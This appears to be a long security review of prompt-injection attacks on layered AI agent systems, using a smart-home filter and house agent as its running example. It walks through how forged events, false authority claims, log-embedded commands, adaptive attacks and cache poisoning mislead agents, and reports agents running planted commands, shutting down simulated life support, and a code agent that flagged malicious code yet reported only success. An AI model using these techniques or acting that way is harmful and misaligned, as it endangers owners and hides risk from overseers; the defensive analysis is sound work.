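Searching for hidden instructions can't catch a false reading. If the owner's phone sends an event that contains only "owner: home", a forged event can contain the same characters. Any test that looks only at those characters must give the same result for both, so the filter either lets the forgery through or blocks the real event too. A more capable model doesn't change this, because the two events differ only in whether the owner is actually at home. The system needs evidence from outside the event to check that.

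Other sensors can supply some of that evidence. If a lamp reports that it is on, nearby light sensors should register more light. *Haunted house* (2022) tested this kind of check in an office set up as a smart home, with 48 sensors and 22 types of event over two weeks.

An attacker can get around such checks by choosing the right moment. Switching on a television also brightens a room, so a forged "light on" event sent just then agrees with the light sensor. If a rule opens the patio door when that light comes on, the forged event opens the door. Ozmen and colleagues examined two checking systems in a studio apartment and a patient room, and found that attackers could evade 71% of the patterns the systems relied on. Adding patterns that combine several events and moving four sensors stopped all of these evasions. This assumes that the attacker can't falsify the sensors used for checking.

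Checking also takes time. *Ruledger* objects that Peeves needs data collected after the event, which doesn't suit rules that must run instantly. The delay probably matters less for a language-model agent, which is slow anyway, and an owner may accept a short wait before a door unlocks.

### Distorted motion data

A fixed rule always reacts to a forged reading in the same way, but a language model might treat it as suspect or make things worse. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that turn data from wearable motion sensors into text and have a language model name the activity. An attack could lead the model to report a fall as normal walking, for example, so that nobody comes to help.

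The study tested 15 attacks on five such systems, using three public datasets. It classes all of them as prompt injection, but some only add noise or a slow drift to the sensor signal and contain no instruction. Each wrong answer was scored from 1 to 5 for how dangerous the mistake would be. Attacks that mixed several methods had the highest average harm score, at 3.97, followed by distorted signals at 3.55, tampering with the full prompt at 3.00, and changes to the text description of the movement at 2.70. The signal average comes from only two attacks, and the scores measure how serious the mistakes were, not how often they happened.

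The study's defence cleans the input, checks whether the motion signal agrees with the text and context, and then has the model reason along several separate paths before answering. On average, it cut attack success from about 61% to 32%. Much of this depends on having a second source to compare with, as in the smart-home checks. In a comparison, a defence that checked only the text left attack success at 74%.

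There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and tested recorded data, not people wearing sensors. For each model that names the activity, the success rate without the defence is identical to the decimal across all five systems, which would be a strange coincidence if the attacks had run on each one separately. The reference list also misattributes a well-known prompt-injection paper. A distorted signal plausibly does more harm than altered wording, since every later step depends on the signal, but the exact scores need replication.

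## How well can a filter tell harmful events from harmless ones?

A filter can combine several checks. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent security system whose input filter uses fixed patterns, a language model and the source of each piece of text.

If SafeHarness screened the courier's webhook, ordinary code would first strip out invisible characters and hidden comments, then check the text against patterns for known injection phrases, which takes almost no time. If a pattern matched, a separate language model, the judge, would receive the text with instructions to keep the facts and remove any commands. SafeHarness therefore passes on unflagged text without further changes, as a detector does, but rewrites flagged text, as a reader does.

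The filter also labels each piece of text with its source and a trust level. Tool results and retrieved documents start at low trust, while user input and messages from other agents start at medium. Flagged text drops to "untrusted", and a language model must then check the agent's next tool call before it runs.

Lin and colleagues present the judge as a defence against reworded attacks that match no pattern. By default, though, the judge only receives text that has already matched a pattern, so a delivery note containing a reworded attack would never reach it. An owner can send everything to the judge, but this requires a model call for each input. The trust levels are also poorly suited to a layered system, because messages between agents start at medium trust. A filter agent's summary of a delivery note could therefore start with more trust than the note itself.

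Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 benchmark tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and five kinds of attack. In the simplest setup, a single agent without extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 49% of the time with no protection and 26% with SafeHarness. But SafeHarness also restricts tools, checks tool calls and undoes harmful changes, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of filtering alone. A separate filter on the agent's inputs and outputs, which is closer to the low-privilege filter this report covers, only cut the rate to 45%. Writing a safety policy into the agent's prompt cut it to 39%. Lin and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat SafeHarness.

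### What the error rates mean for a house

A filter can miss an attack by treating a harmful event as harmless, or raise a false alarm by treating a harmless event as harmful. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because harmless events are much more common than harmful ones.

Suppose the cameras, sensors and delivery services of a busy house produce 2,000 events a day, or 14,000 a week, and one event a week is hostile. The filter catches 95% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In an average week it flags about 140 harmless events and 0.95 hostile ones, so the share of its alarms that are real is:

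0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 140) ≈ 0.7%

That is about one alarm in 150. The filter also misses 5% of the year's 52 hostile events, which is two or three attacks.

Catching more attacks would barely change the first figure. A filter that caught 99% of hostile events would miss about one every two years but still raise 140 false alarms a week. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 15,000 harmless events.

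If the filter silently drops everything it flags, the owner loses 20 genuine events a day, which might include the one about the parcel. If it asks the owner about each one instead, nearly all of the 20 daily questions will be about harmless events, and the owner will probably start approving them without reading them.

The owner can reduce false alarms by screening only events that contain free text. Most of the 2,000 events are probably bare readings and fixed labels, which can't contain an instruction. If only 20 events a day contain free text and the hostile event is always among them, the same filter raises one or two false alarms a week, and about 40% of its alarms are real. Forged readings would go unscreened, but a filter that looks only at an event's content can't catch those anyway.

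All of this assumes a filter that catches 95% of attacks. Several published tests have found much lower figures.

### Commands hidden in cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested commercial detectors and language models on cloud logs, which record errors and changes in cloud services. Shah wrote 32 items containing a command an attacker would want an agent to run, plus 10 harmless ones, and surrounded them with realistic log material. The agent's tools appeared to run commands but only recorded them.

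The detectors missed almost all of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source detector from the security company Protect AI each flagged one, and Google Cloud's Model Armor flagged none. Protect AI's detector also flagged one of the harmless logs. Amazon's product didn't inspect tool results at all. Yet the detectors recognised the same commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Shah attributes this to planted commands looking normal among timestamps and error messages. If the house's filter caught only 1 attack in 32, it would miss about 50 of the 52 hostile events in a year.

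The models varied much more. Shah ran each attack five times on each of eight models, for 160 runs per model. When the prompt told the agent to investigate and fix problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the planted command in 54% of runs, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next in 33%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, had the highest rate, at 86%. When the prompt told the agent only to report its findings, every model except Llama ran the command in 2% of runs or fewer. This is encouraging for a filter agent, which only reads and reports.

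Some models recognised an attack and still behaved dangerously. Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the injection in 72% of runs, but in 19% it ran a dangerous command that it had come up with itself. It ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, so the attacks seem to have influenced it. Opus 4.6 ran a dangerous command in 16% of runs with attacks and 18% of runs without, which suggests that much of the risk came from its general readiness to make changes.

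In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised an entry as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, and carried out the rest. A filter agent that edited events this way could pass the privileged agent a harmful request without its most obvious warning sign.

Shah wrote every attack by hand and used fixed patterns to decide which commands counted as dangerous, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between 0% and 54% is too large for these methods to explain.

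### Changing the filter's verdict

A filter agent with no tools can't run a planted command, so an attacker would instead try to change its verdict or summary. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested both attacks on the kind of assistant that helps a company's security team read its logs. It used only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the differences between tasks are more useful than the exact rates, which are out of date.

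For each test, the researchers generated 200 logs, of which 120 recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database. They added text to fields that an outsider controls in these 120 logs. They then asked the model to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried all 48 combinations of four kinds of added text, four levels of defence and the three tasks.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious log as benign. False claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defence. Marking each field and telling the model that the contents were untrusted data cut this rate to 15%.

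Adding more defences on top of that one didn't help. With a program that removed suspicious phrases, the rate was 22%, a change within the margin of error. When the researchers instead limited the model's output to fixed choices, the rate was 33%. Pandey and Bhujang point out that this limit takes effect only after the model has read the false claim.

These results suggest that a fixed list of attack patterns can quickly go out of date. SafeHarness's list includes phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, but GPT-4o-mini resisted that attack without any help in the labelling test. By contrast, a simple simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time.

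Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. With no defence, text that imitated the log's structure produced a misleading summary in 96% of cases. The rate was 27% with phrase removal and 38% with fixed output choices. The misleading summaries usually left the attack out or played it down rather than describing it as benign, so a monitor that only looked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

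This is especially a problem for readers, because a reader also chooses what to mention and how to word it, while a detector only has to get one decision right. If the reader leaves something out of the handoff, the house agent has no sign that anything is missing.

### Telling the owner from the television

The success rates in *Poisoning the Watchtower* cover only malicious logs, so they don't measure false alarms. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines both missed attacks and false alarms in a smart home, where a filter has to tell a real command from speech on the television.

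The researchers acted out and filmed 17 short scenes, each with an action that the system could take. In 14 scenes it should not have acted without asking, for example because the speaker was talking to another person or because a yoga pose looked like a fall. The other three scenes, two with genuine commands and one with a real fall, called for action.

Simple detectors, such as one that listens for a wake word, acted in all 17 scenes, which was correct in the three real cases and wrong in the other 14. Zhang and colleagues recorded what each detector would be expected to do instead of running it, so real products would probably do somewhat better on the 14 and worse on the three.

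Language models that also take in images or sound had the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues tested nine set-ups, some with one model and some with several. Eight took none of the three required actions, the ninth took one, and none raised the alarm for the fall. Some set-ups usually asked the user what to do, which counted as not acting. One of these changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers repeated the test, so its questions didn't reflect careful judgement.

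A filter can fail in this way and still have high accuracy. The set-up with the highest accuracy blocked everything, and it scored 82% only because blocking was right in 14 of 17 scenes. In the house, a filter that let every event through would be more than 99.99% accurate.

The sample includes only three genuine commands, so each one changes the success rate by 33 percentage points. A system that normally carried out half of all genuine commands would fail all three about one time in eight by chance. The researchers also wrote and performed the scenes themselves and ran most set-ups only once. The study shows that both failures can occur, but its percentages are very weak evidence of how common they are.

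Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. A sensitive motion sensor could detect a possible fall, and a model could then rule out yoga. A system that always chose correctly between the simple detectors and their vision model would get 16 of the 17 scenes right, but nobody has yet built the part that chooses.

### Attackers who revise their messages

The attacks in these studies did not adapt to the filter, but a real attacker can revise a message until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero.

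Four of the defences were detectors. The table shows how they performed when placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a benchmark of office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with the benchmark.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
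| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, so it would have looked perfect in an ordinary test. It also held up best against adaptive attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the filter. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary tasks but stopped very few attacks.

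Making a detector stricter doesn't solve this. Many of the successful messages looked like routine workplace notes, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such messages without also flagging many harmless ones. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

A better model behind the detector helped more. With GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and 49% to 81% of the time with one.

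The automated attacks had two advantages over someone writing delivery notes, since they received the detector's score after each attempt and could try up to 800 times. But Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded in all 29, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

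### A small model reading the worst text

A cheap filter agent still reads everything that strangers write, and taking away its tools doesn't make its verdicts or summaries any more reliable.

OpenClaw supports its warning about small models with the contest of 272,000 attacks mentioned earlier. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the paper on that contest, reports less clear-cut results. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI labs and government institutes, and 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, including some in home automation. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Overall, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or about 3%.

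OpenClaw notes that robustness rose with capability within a model family. The Claude 4.5 models fit this pattern, with Sonnet, at 1.0%, between the small Haiku and the more robust Opus. However, Haiku ran with extended reasoning on and the other two with it off, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Across all the models, the link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think how a company trains its models matters more.

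Newer results don't show a simple advantage for larger models either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, the most capable of the three models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. An owner choosing a filter model would do better to look up each model's results than to judge by size or price.

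The contest's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over every attempt, including those by beginners, and it leaves out successful attempts that participants didn't submit for judging. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which very strong attacks succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred.

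If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model resists some attacks no matter how often the attacker tries. Even so, the success rate per attempt can badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

Models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held that year with 1.8 million attempts, in which the strongest attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time within ten attempts against most models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a more recent Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic calls the later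 Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect attacks. These tests use different attacks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clear.

These figures come mostly from large models and measure whether an agent takes a harmful action. A filter agent could score perfectly on such a test and still write a misleading summary, as GPT-4o-mini often did.

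Multiplying the failure rates of two models in a row gives the right overall rate only if the models fail independently. If they do, and the filter missed 5% of attacks while the house agent fell for 1%, 1 attack in 2,000 would succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against one model and tried them on other models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. So an attack that can mislead a strong privileged agent may well mislead a weaker filter too. The risk is greatest when the filter is a detector, because both models then read the same wording.

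### What an imperfect filter is worth

Nasr and colleagues bypassed every detector they tried, but they still consider detectors useful because detectors are easy to install and block crude attacks. In their Gemini tests, adding a detector raised the median number of attempts before a successful attack from 13 to between 21 and 46.

Other safeguards have made a larger difference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Anthropic's added protections cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser to 0.5%. The protections helped less against a persistent attacker in an earlier test, in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without the protections and 57.1% with them.

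How much the extra attempts hinder an attacker depends on the kind of event. A website visitor can send thousands of requests for almost nothing, so needing 46 attempts instead of 13 hardly matters. Someone who attacks through delivery notes has to book a parcel for each attempt, usually with an account and a payment, and gets no reply from the filter to learn from. Tripling the attempts means booking three times as many parcels, which leaves a trail back to the account.

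Each failed attempt also gives the owner a chance to notice the attack and block the sender, but the owner will probably miss the warning if it arrives among 140 false alarms.

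## How does a misled filter lead to misuse of the privileged agent?

A filter agent with no tools can't take a harmful action itself, such as opening a door, so an attacker who misleads it still needs the privileged agent to act. The filter can repeat the attacker's instruction in its summary, or report a false fact or label that makes a harmful action look right. If it can call or message a more privileged agent, it can ask that agent to take the action. If the two agents share files, credentials or a cache, the attacker may not need the filter to pass anything on.

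### An instruction that survives the summary

Suppose the courier's delivery note contains an instruction to unlock the front door at two o'clock. Even an accurate summary from the filter may include the driver's request. The house agent then has both the request and a tool that can unlock the door.

Misleading the filter is often not enough to make the privileged agent act on an injected instruction. In Cheng and Tsao's email experiment, most injections left traces in the summaries, yet only two of the 649 attacks worked. A summary usually presents the instruction as something a stranger wants, which gives the privileged agent a chance to decline. But a filter that writes briefly may leave out the few words that attribute the instruction to the stranger. If a handoff to a house agent mentions only the door and the time, the agent could take it for part of the day's plan.

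### A false fact that makes the action look right

In the harmless delivery, the lock stayed shut because the house agent had no reason to open it. A false statement can give it one. Suppose the owner has told the house agent to let couriers leave heavy parcels in the hall if the owner has agreed beforehand, and the note contains a false statement that the owner agreed this morning. The filter passes this on accurately. The house agent compares it with the standing instructions and opens the door as instructed.

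A false fact in a delivery note is harder to spot than an injected instruction, because the instruction is out of place there and the false fact reads like a true one. Exposing the false fact requires outside evidence, such as the owner's own record of what they agreed to.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) offers some evidence that current models resist plain orders better than subtle misdirection. It compares injections that push an agent towards a fixed goal with injections that push it towards a wrong result close to the user's own task, using seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and similar tasks. With a single attempt, the fixed-goal injections succeeded at most 2.2% of the time, while those aimed at a nearby wrong result succeeded 3.4% to 16.4% of the time. With three attempts, the success rate for nearby wrong results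 rose to between 7.5% and 32.4%.

When the nearby result was harmful and not just wrong, the single-attempt rates were lower, at 1.4% to 5.7%, so the models may have caught some of the harm. These attacks are all injections, not pure false facts, but the pattern suggests that an attack does better when it stays close to the agent's normal work. Opening a door for a delivery is close to the house agent's normal work, and it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the owner never agreed to it.

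A false label can have the same effect with even less text. If the handoff has a field for whether the sender is known, the privileged agent can't tell how the filter chose the field's value.

Ordinary code can produce false labels too. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) analyzes 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between the end of January and mid-April 2026. In 13 of them, the code that checked senders against the owner's list of approved contacts accepted a name that the sender could change. A stranger who took an approved contact's name could pass as that contact, and every later agent would have received the wrong label. In the two fixes that the paper describes in detail, the developers removed name matching and kept only the check on permanent account identifiers.

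### Do models trust other agents more than outside text?

Whether a bad handoff succeeds depends partly on how the privileged agent treats messages from other agents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* by trying to get each of 18 models available in July 2025 to install malware.

They used three set-ups. In the simplest, the attacker wrote directly to an agent that could run commands. In the second, the attacker hid the text in a document that the agent looked up while answering an ordinary question. The third was close to a filter agent with a privileged agent behind it. One agent read the documents and talked to the user but couldn't run commands, while the other could run commands but received only what the first passed on.

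The direct attack compromised 17 of the 18 models, the attack through a document compromised 15, and the attack through another agent compromised all 18. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 refused to run the command when it came from a document but ran it when another agent sent it. In the two-agent attacks, users still got a correct answer to their original question, so they had no sign that anything was wrong.

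To get the 100% figure, Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. If the runs were independent, a model on which the attack worked only 10% of the time would still have about an 85% chance of counting as vulnerable after 18 runs. A better comparison is the success rate of the most effective prompt, which was 78% through a document and 100% through the other agent.

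The second agent also had only one job, to carry out whatever the first one sent, so its obedience may reflect that job more than any general trust in other agents. But a house agent instructed to act on the filter's summaries would be in a similar position.

Lupinacci and colleagues then repeated the attacks on three of the models with a much narrower tool, which only checked whether another computer was responding. A single agent that read the attacker's text could still misuse this tool to run the malware. In the two-agent set-up, the second agent took the computer's address from the message and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. The attack worked again on all three models when the tool gave access to a program that can start other programs. A narrow tool therefore helps if it really is narrow, but not when the attacker wants the tool's normal function, such as unlocking the door.

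Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found a related weakness in models from 2024. They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks that coordinate several agents. In a typical attack, one agent opened the attacker's web page and found what looked like an error message, whose proposed fix involved running the attacker's code. The agent reported the error, the orchestrator tried to work around it, and another agent ran the code. Orchestrators need such reports to recover from genuine errors, so this one gave little sign of an attack. Triedman and colleagues describe the first agent as a confused deputy because it turned the attacker's request into a report from a trusted agent.

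The attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and its settings, while standard prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but it ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts using this attack. These rates are now dated, but one kind of failure could affect a layered system with any model. In several runs, the agent that wrote the code recognised it as malicious and added warnings, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. Similarly, a filter that recognises an attack doesn't protect the privileged agent if it leaves the warning out of what it passes on.

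The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each, on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Injections in retrieved documents and other tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for injections that one agent passed to another. These agents seem to have trusted each other less than they trusted outside text. However, the study also used 2024 models, and it reports only the highest success rate among three models for each kind of attack.

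Paul and Nandy cut the rate for messages between agents from 31% to 2.8% by having agents sign their messages and record who contributed to them. Signatures should stop an outsider from forging a message. But a misled filter would still sign its summary, so the signature alone has the same limit as the signature on the courier's webhook.

These results may differ because models respond to where a text appears as well as who wrote it. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) gave ten models the same injected text, either in a tool's description or in its output. Models designed for agent work followed it 53.3% of the time in a description and 6.7% in an output. For general models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Tool descriptions normally come from developers, so it makes sense for a model to treat them as instructions. The study didn't test handoffs, but a model may well be less likely to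 follow instructions in a summary that arrives as a tool result than in one that arrives as a user message.

OpenClaw used to store messages from other agents as user turns, because many model providers accept only alternating turns from a user and an assistant. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the receiving model couldn't tell such a message from something the owner had typed. Since the fix, OpenClaw has recorded where each message came from and added a short label for the model, but the message still occupies a user turn. Of the 470 advisories, this was the only one about communication between agents. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low number to the newness of such systems, not to a lack of risk.

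A label can also increase trust. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated life-support system and sent them messages designed to make them shut it down. The messages were labelled as coming from a peer, labelled as trusted, or left unlabelled. Grok 4.7 shut the system down in 0 of 6 runs with the peer label and 1 of 6 without a label, compared with 4 of 22 and 3 of 6 for the older Grok 4.6. When the messages were labelled as trusted, however, the attack remained fully effective against Grok 4.7. GPT-6 shut the system down only once, and the system was running again by the next watch.

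These samples are small, and life support is very different from parcel deliveries. Still, newer models clearly don't obey every message from another agent. An owner who tells the house agent to trust the filter's messages may undo that improvement.

### A filter that recruits a stronger agent

If the filter has a tool for messaging other agents, the courier's note could lead it to ask the house agent to open the door. This differs from a bad summary because the filter starts a new task in its own name. On some platforms, the attacker doesn't need to know that the house agent exists, because the platform looks for a suitable agent automatically.

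AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, found this behaviour in ServiceNow in 2025. Companies use ServiceNow for work such as managing IT requests. When one of its AI agents can't complete a task alone, the platform can search for another agent to help.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up one ServiceNow agent that read and categorised support tickets and another that could read, create and change records. Costello then used a low-privilege account to file a ticket with an injected instruction in its description. When an administrator had the first agent process this ticket, the agent couldn't carry out the instruction, so ServiceNow brought in the second agent. That agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-privilege account could read them. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user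 administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded.

By default, ServiceNow's agents act with the permissions of the person who starts them, even if someone else wrote the text they read. In this case, an administrator started them. The failure is the same as in Hardy's compiler, with a support ticket in place of the file name. No person starts an agent when a webhook arrives, so in the house example the outcome would depend on the permissions the owner gave the agents in advance.

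Two defaults made the recruitment possible. ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same team if a company deployed them in the same place, such as one chat assistant, and it let agents on a team find each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this was intended and updated its documentation to explain it better. Costello agreed that the AI had no bug and called the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025).

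AppOmni advises companies to put agents with different duties on separate teams and to have a person approve powerful actions. It has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but ServiceNow disputed only whether the behaviour counted as a flaw. OpenClaw's defaults are similarly open, which is why its recommended email reader has no tool for contacting other agents.

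### Separate agents with a shared cache

A filter can also affect the house agent without sending it anything. If the filter can save files in the folder from which the house agent loads its settings, an attacker who controls the filter could change those settings while still sending a handoff about only a heavy box. The change might not take effect for days. Giving the filter the house agent's password for the lock would be a simpler mistake with the same result, since the filter could then open the door itself.

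Something similar happened to Cline, an open-source programming assistant with about five million installations. In December 2025, its developers added an agent that responded to new issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt.

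According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the agent could read the project's code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. It also had no direct access to the credentials for publishing new versions. But it could run shell commands, and it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker who controlled the agent could place altered files in that cache. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker's code would run with access to the publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's regular releases.

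The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) described this weakness in *Clinejection* after testing the first step on a copy of the project. The injected title imitated a routine error, much like the web pages in Triedman's experiments. The agent ran the planted command in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest described earlier.

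Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. After Khan published the details on February 9, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line program. On February 11, Cline told Khan that it had replaced all the publishing credentials. On February 17, someone used the still-active token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later.

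Accounts of the break-in differ slightly. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3. He considered the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan published his report, then used the agent to steal the credentials.

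Cline said the harm to users was low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. But it called the design "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access," and admitted to Khan that its slow response was unacceptable. Cline no longer uses caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it says any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

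Someone who checked only the agent's GitHub permissions would have found them suitably limited. The dangerous connection was through the build system's cache, which didn't appear in the agent's list of tools.

### Reasonable assumptions that fail together

Agents on a home computer can have hidden connections of this kind inside a single program. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw's runtime in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They point out that in OpenClaw and similar local agents, the code that builds prompts, interprets the model's replies, runs tools and checks permissions all has the same privileges on the computer. No internal boundary stops a fault in one part from affecting the others.

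In OpenSSH, the operating system kept the two processes apart. By contrast, a filter agent and a house agent in the same runtime may have separate lists of tools, but the same program enforces both. OpenClaw can also run an agent's tools in a sandbox, but that protection depends on other code too. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw once passed on the sandbox's settings without checking them, so anyone who could influence those settings could open a way out of the sandbox. The developers added nearly 700 lines of code to fix this.

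Such a program can be unsafe even when each of its parts works correctly. In one of the audit's examples, a model refuses a dangerous request, but the code that interprets its reply removes the refusal. In another, a harmless add-on runs its setup code before the permission check. Testing the model or the add-on alone would not reveal these problems.

Standard code scanners miss most of these faults. Zhang and colleagues tested two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 OpenClaw advisories published after the team had finished writing its own detection rules. Semgrep detected 22% of the flaws and CodeQL detected 14%. Adding the team's rules for agent software raised these rates to 67% and 75%. This measure is generous, because any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw counted as a detection. The team also checked by hand 50 warnings that its rules produced on OpenClaw's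 current code, and only six pointed to real problems.

Suwansathit and colleagues give the clearest example of assumptions that fail together. Three parts of OpenClaw each trusted something that another part should have checked:

- The code for outgoing messages assumed that whatever called it would supply a safe gateway address.
- The code for agents' tools assumed that an agent would name only safe addresses, although nothing enforced this.
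- The gateway assumed that anyone allowed to run commands could also change the rules for approving commands.

Each assumption is reasonable if only the owner and a well-behaved agent use the system. Together, they let a misled agent expose the token that controls the gateway. An attacker with that token could then approve commands and run them on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's maintainers rated the individual flaws moderate or high, but none of those ratings reflects the flaws' combined effect.

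The developers have fixed all three flaws. They restricted the addresses an agent can name and blocked the route for changing the approval rules. Suwansathit and colleagues still expect similar chains to be hard to eliminate, because OpenClaw makes its trust decisions separately in many places instead of applying one policy throughout. A filter agent with no tool that accepts a gateway address could not have started this chain.

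## What information can the filter safely pass on?

If the filter agent and the house agent share no files, credentials or cache, a misled filter can affect the house agent only through the handoff. The handoff's format limits what effect it can have. The table shows the courier's message about the heavy parcel in four formats, from strictest to loosest.

| Format | What the house agent receives | What it loses |
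|---|---|---|
| Opaque reference | "Message 1, from the courier", without the text | Everything in the message |
| Typed fields | Kind: delivery due. Urgency: 3. Someone needed at home: yes | Anything without its own field, such as the weight |
| Short hint | "Heavy box today, 2 to 3 pm, someone should be in" | Whatever doesn't fit |
| Free summary | As much text as the filter writes | Whatever the filter leaves out |

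### A reference that the house agent can't read

Willison's Dual LLM pattern lets the privileged model handle a message without ever receiving text from the quarantined model. A controller, an ordinary program that sits between the two models, gives each piece of untrusted text a name, which the privileged model uses in place of the text.

When a user requests a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. When the privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2, the controller shows the user the summary itself. The house agent could forward the courier's message to the owner's phone in the same way.

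This gives a strong guarantee, because a model can't follow instructions in text that never enters its context, however weak the model or clever the attacker.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to analyse a design in which a fixed plan controls the tools and a quarantined model answers questions about untrusted text. An injection can't add a tool call, but this guarantee doesn't cover the content of the answers. An injection can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. For example, a plan might give the quarantined model an email and the user's private notes, ask for a reply, and send it. The email can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends to the attacker.

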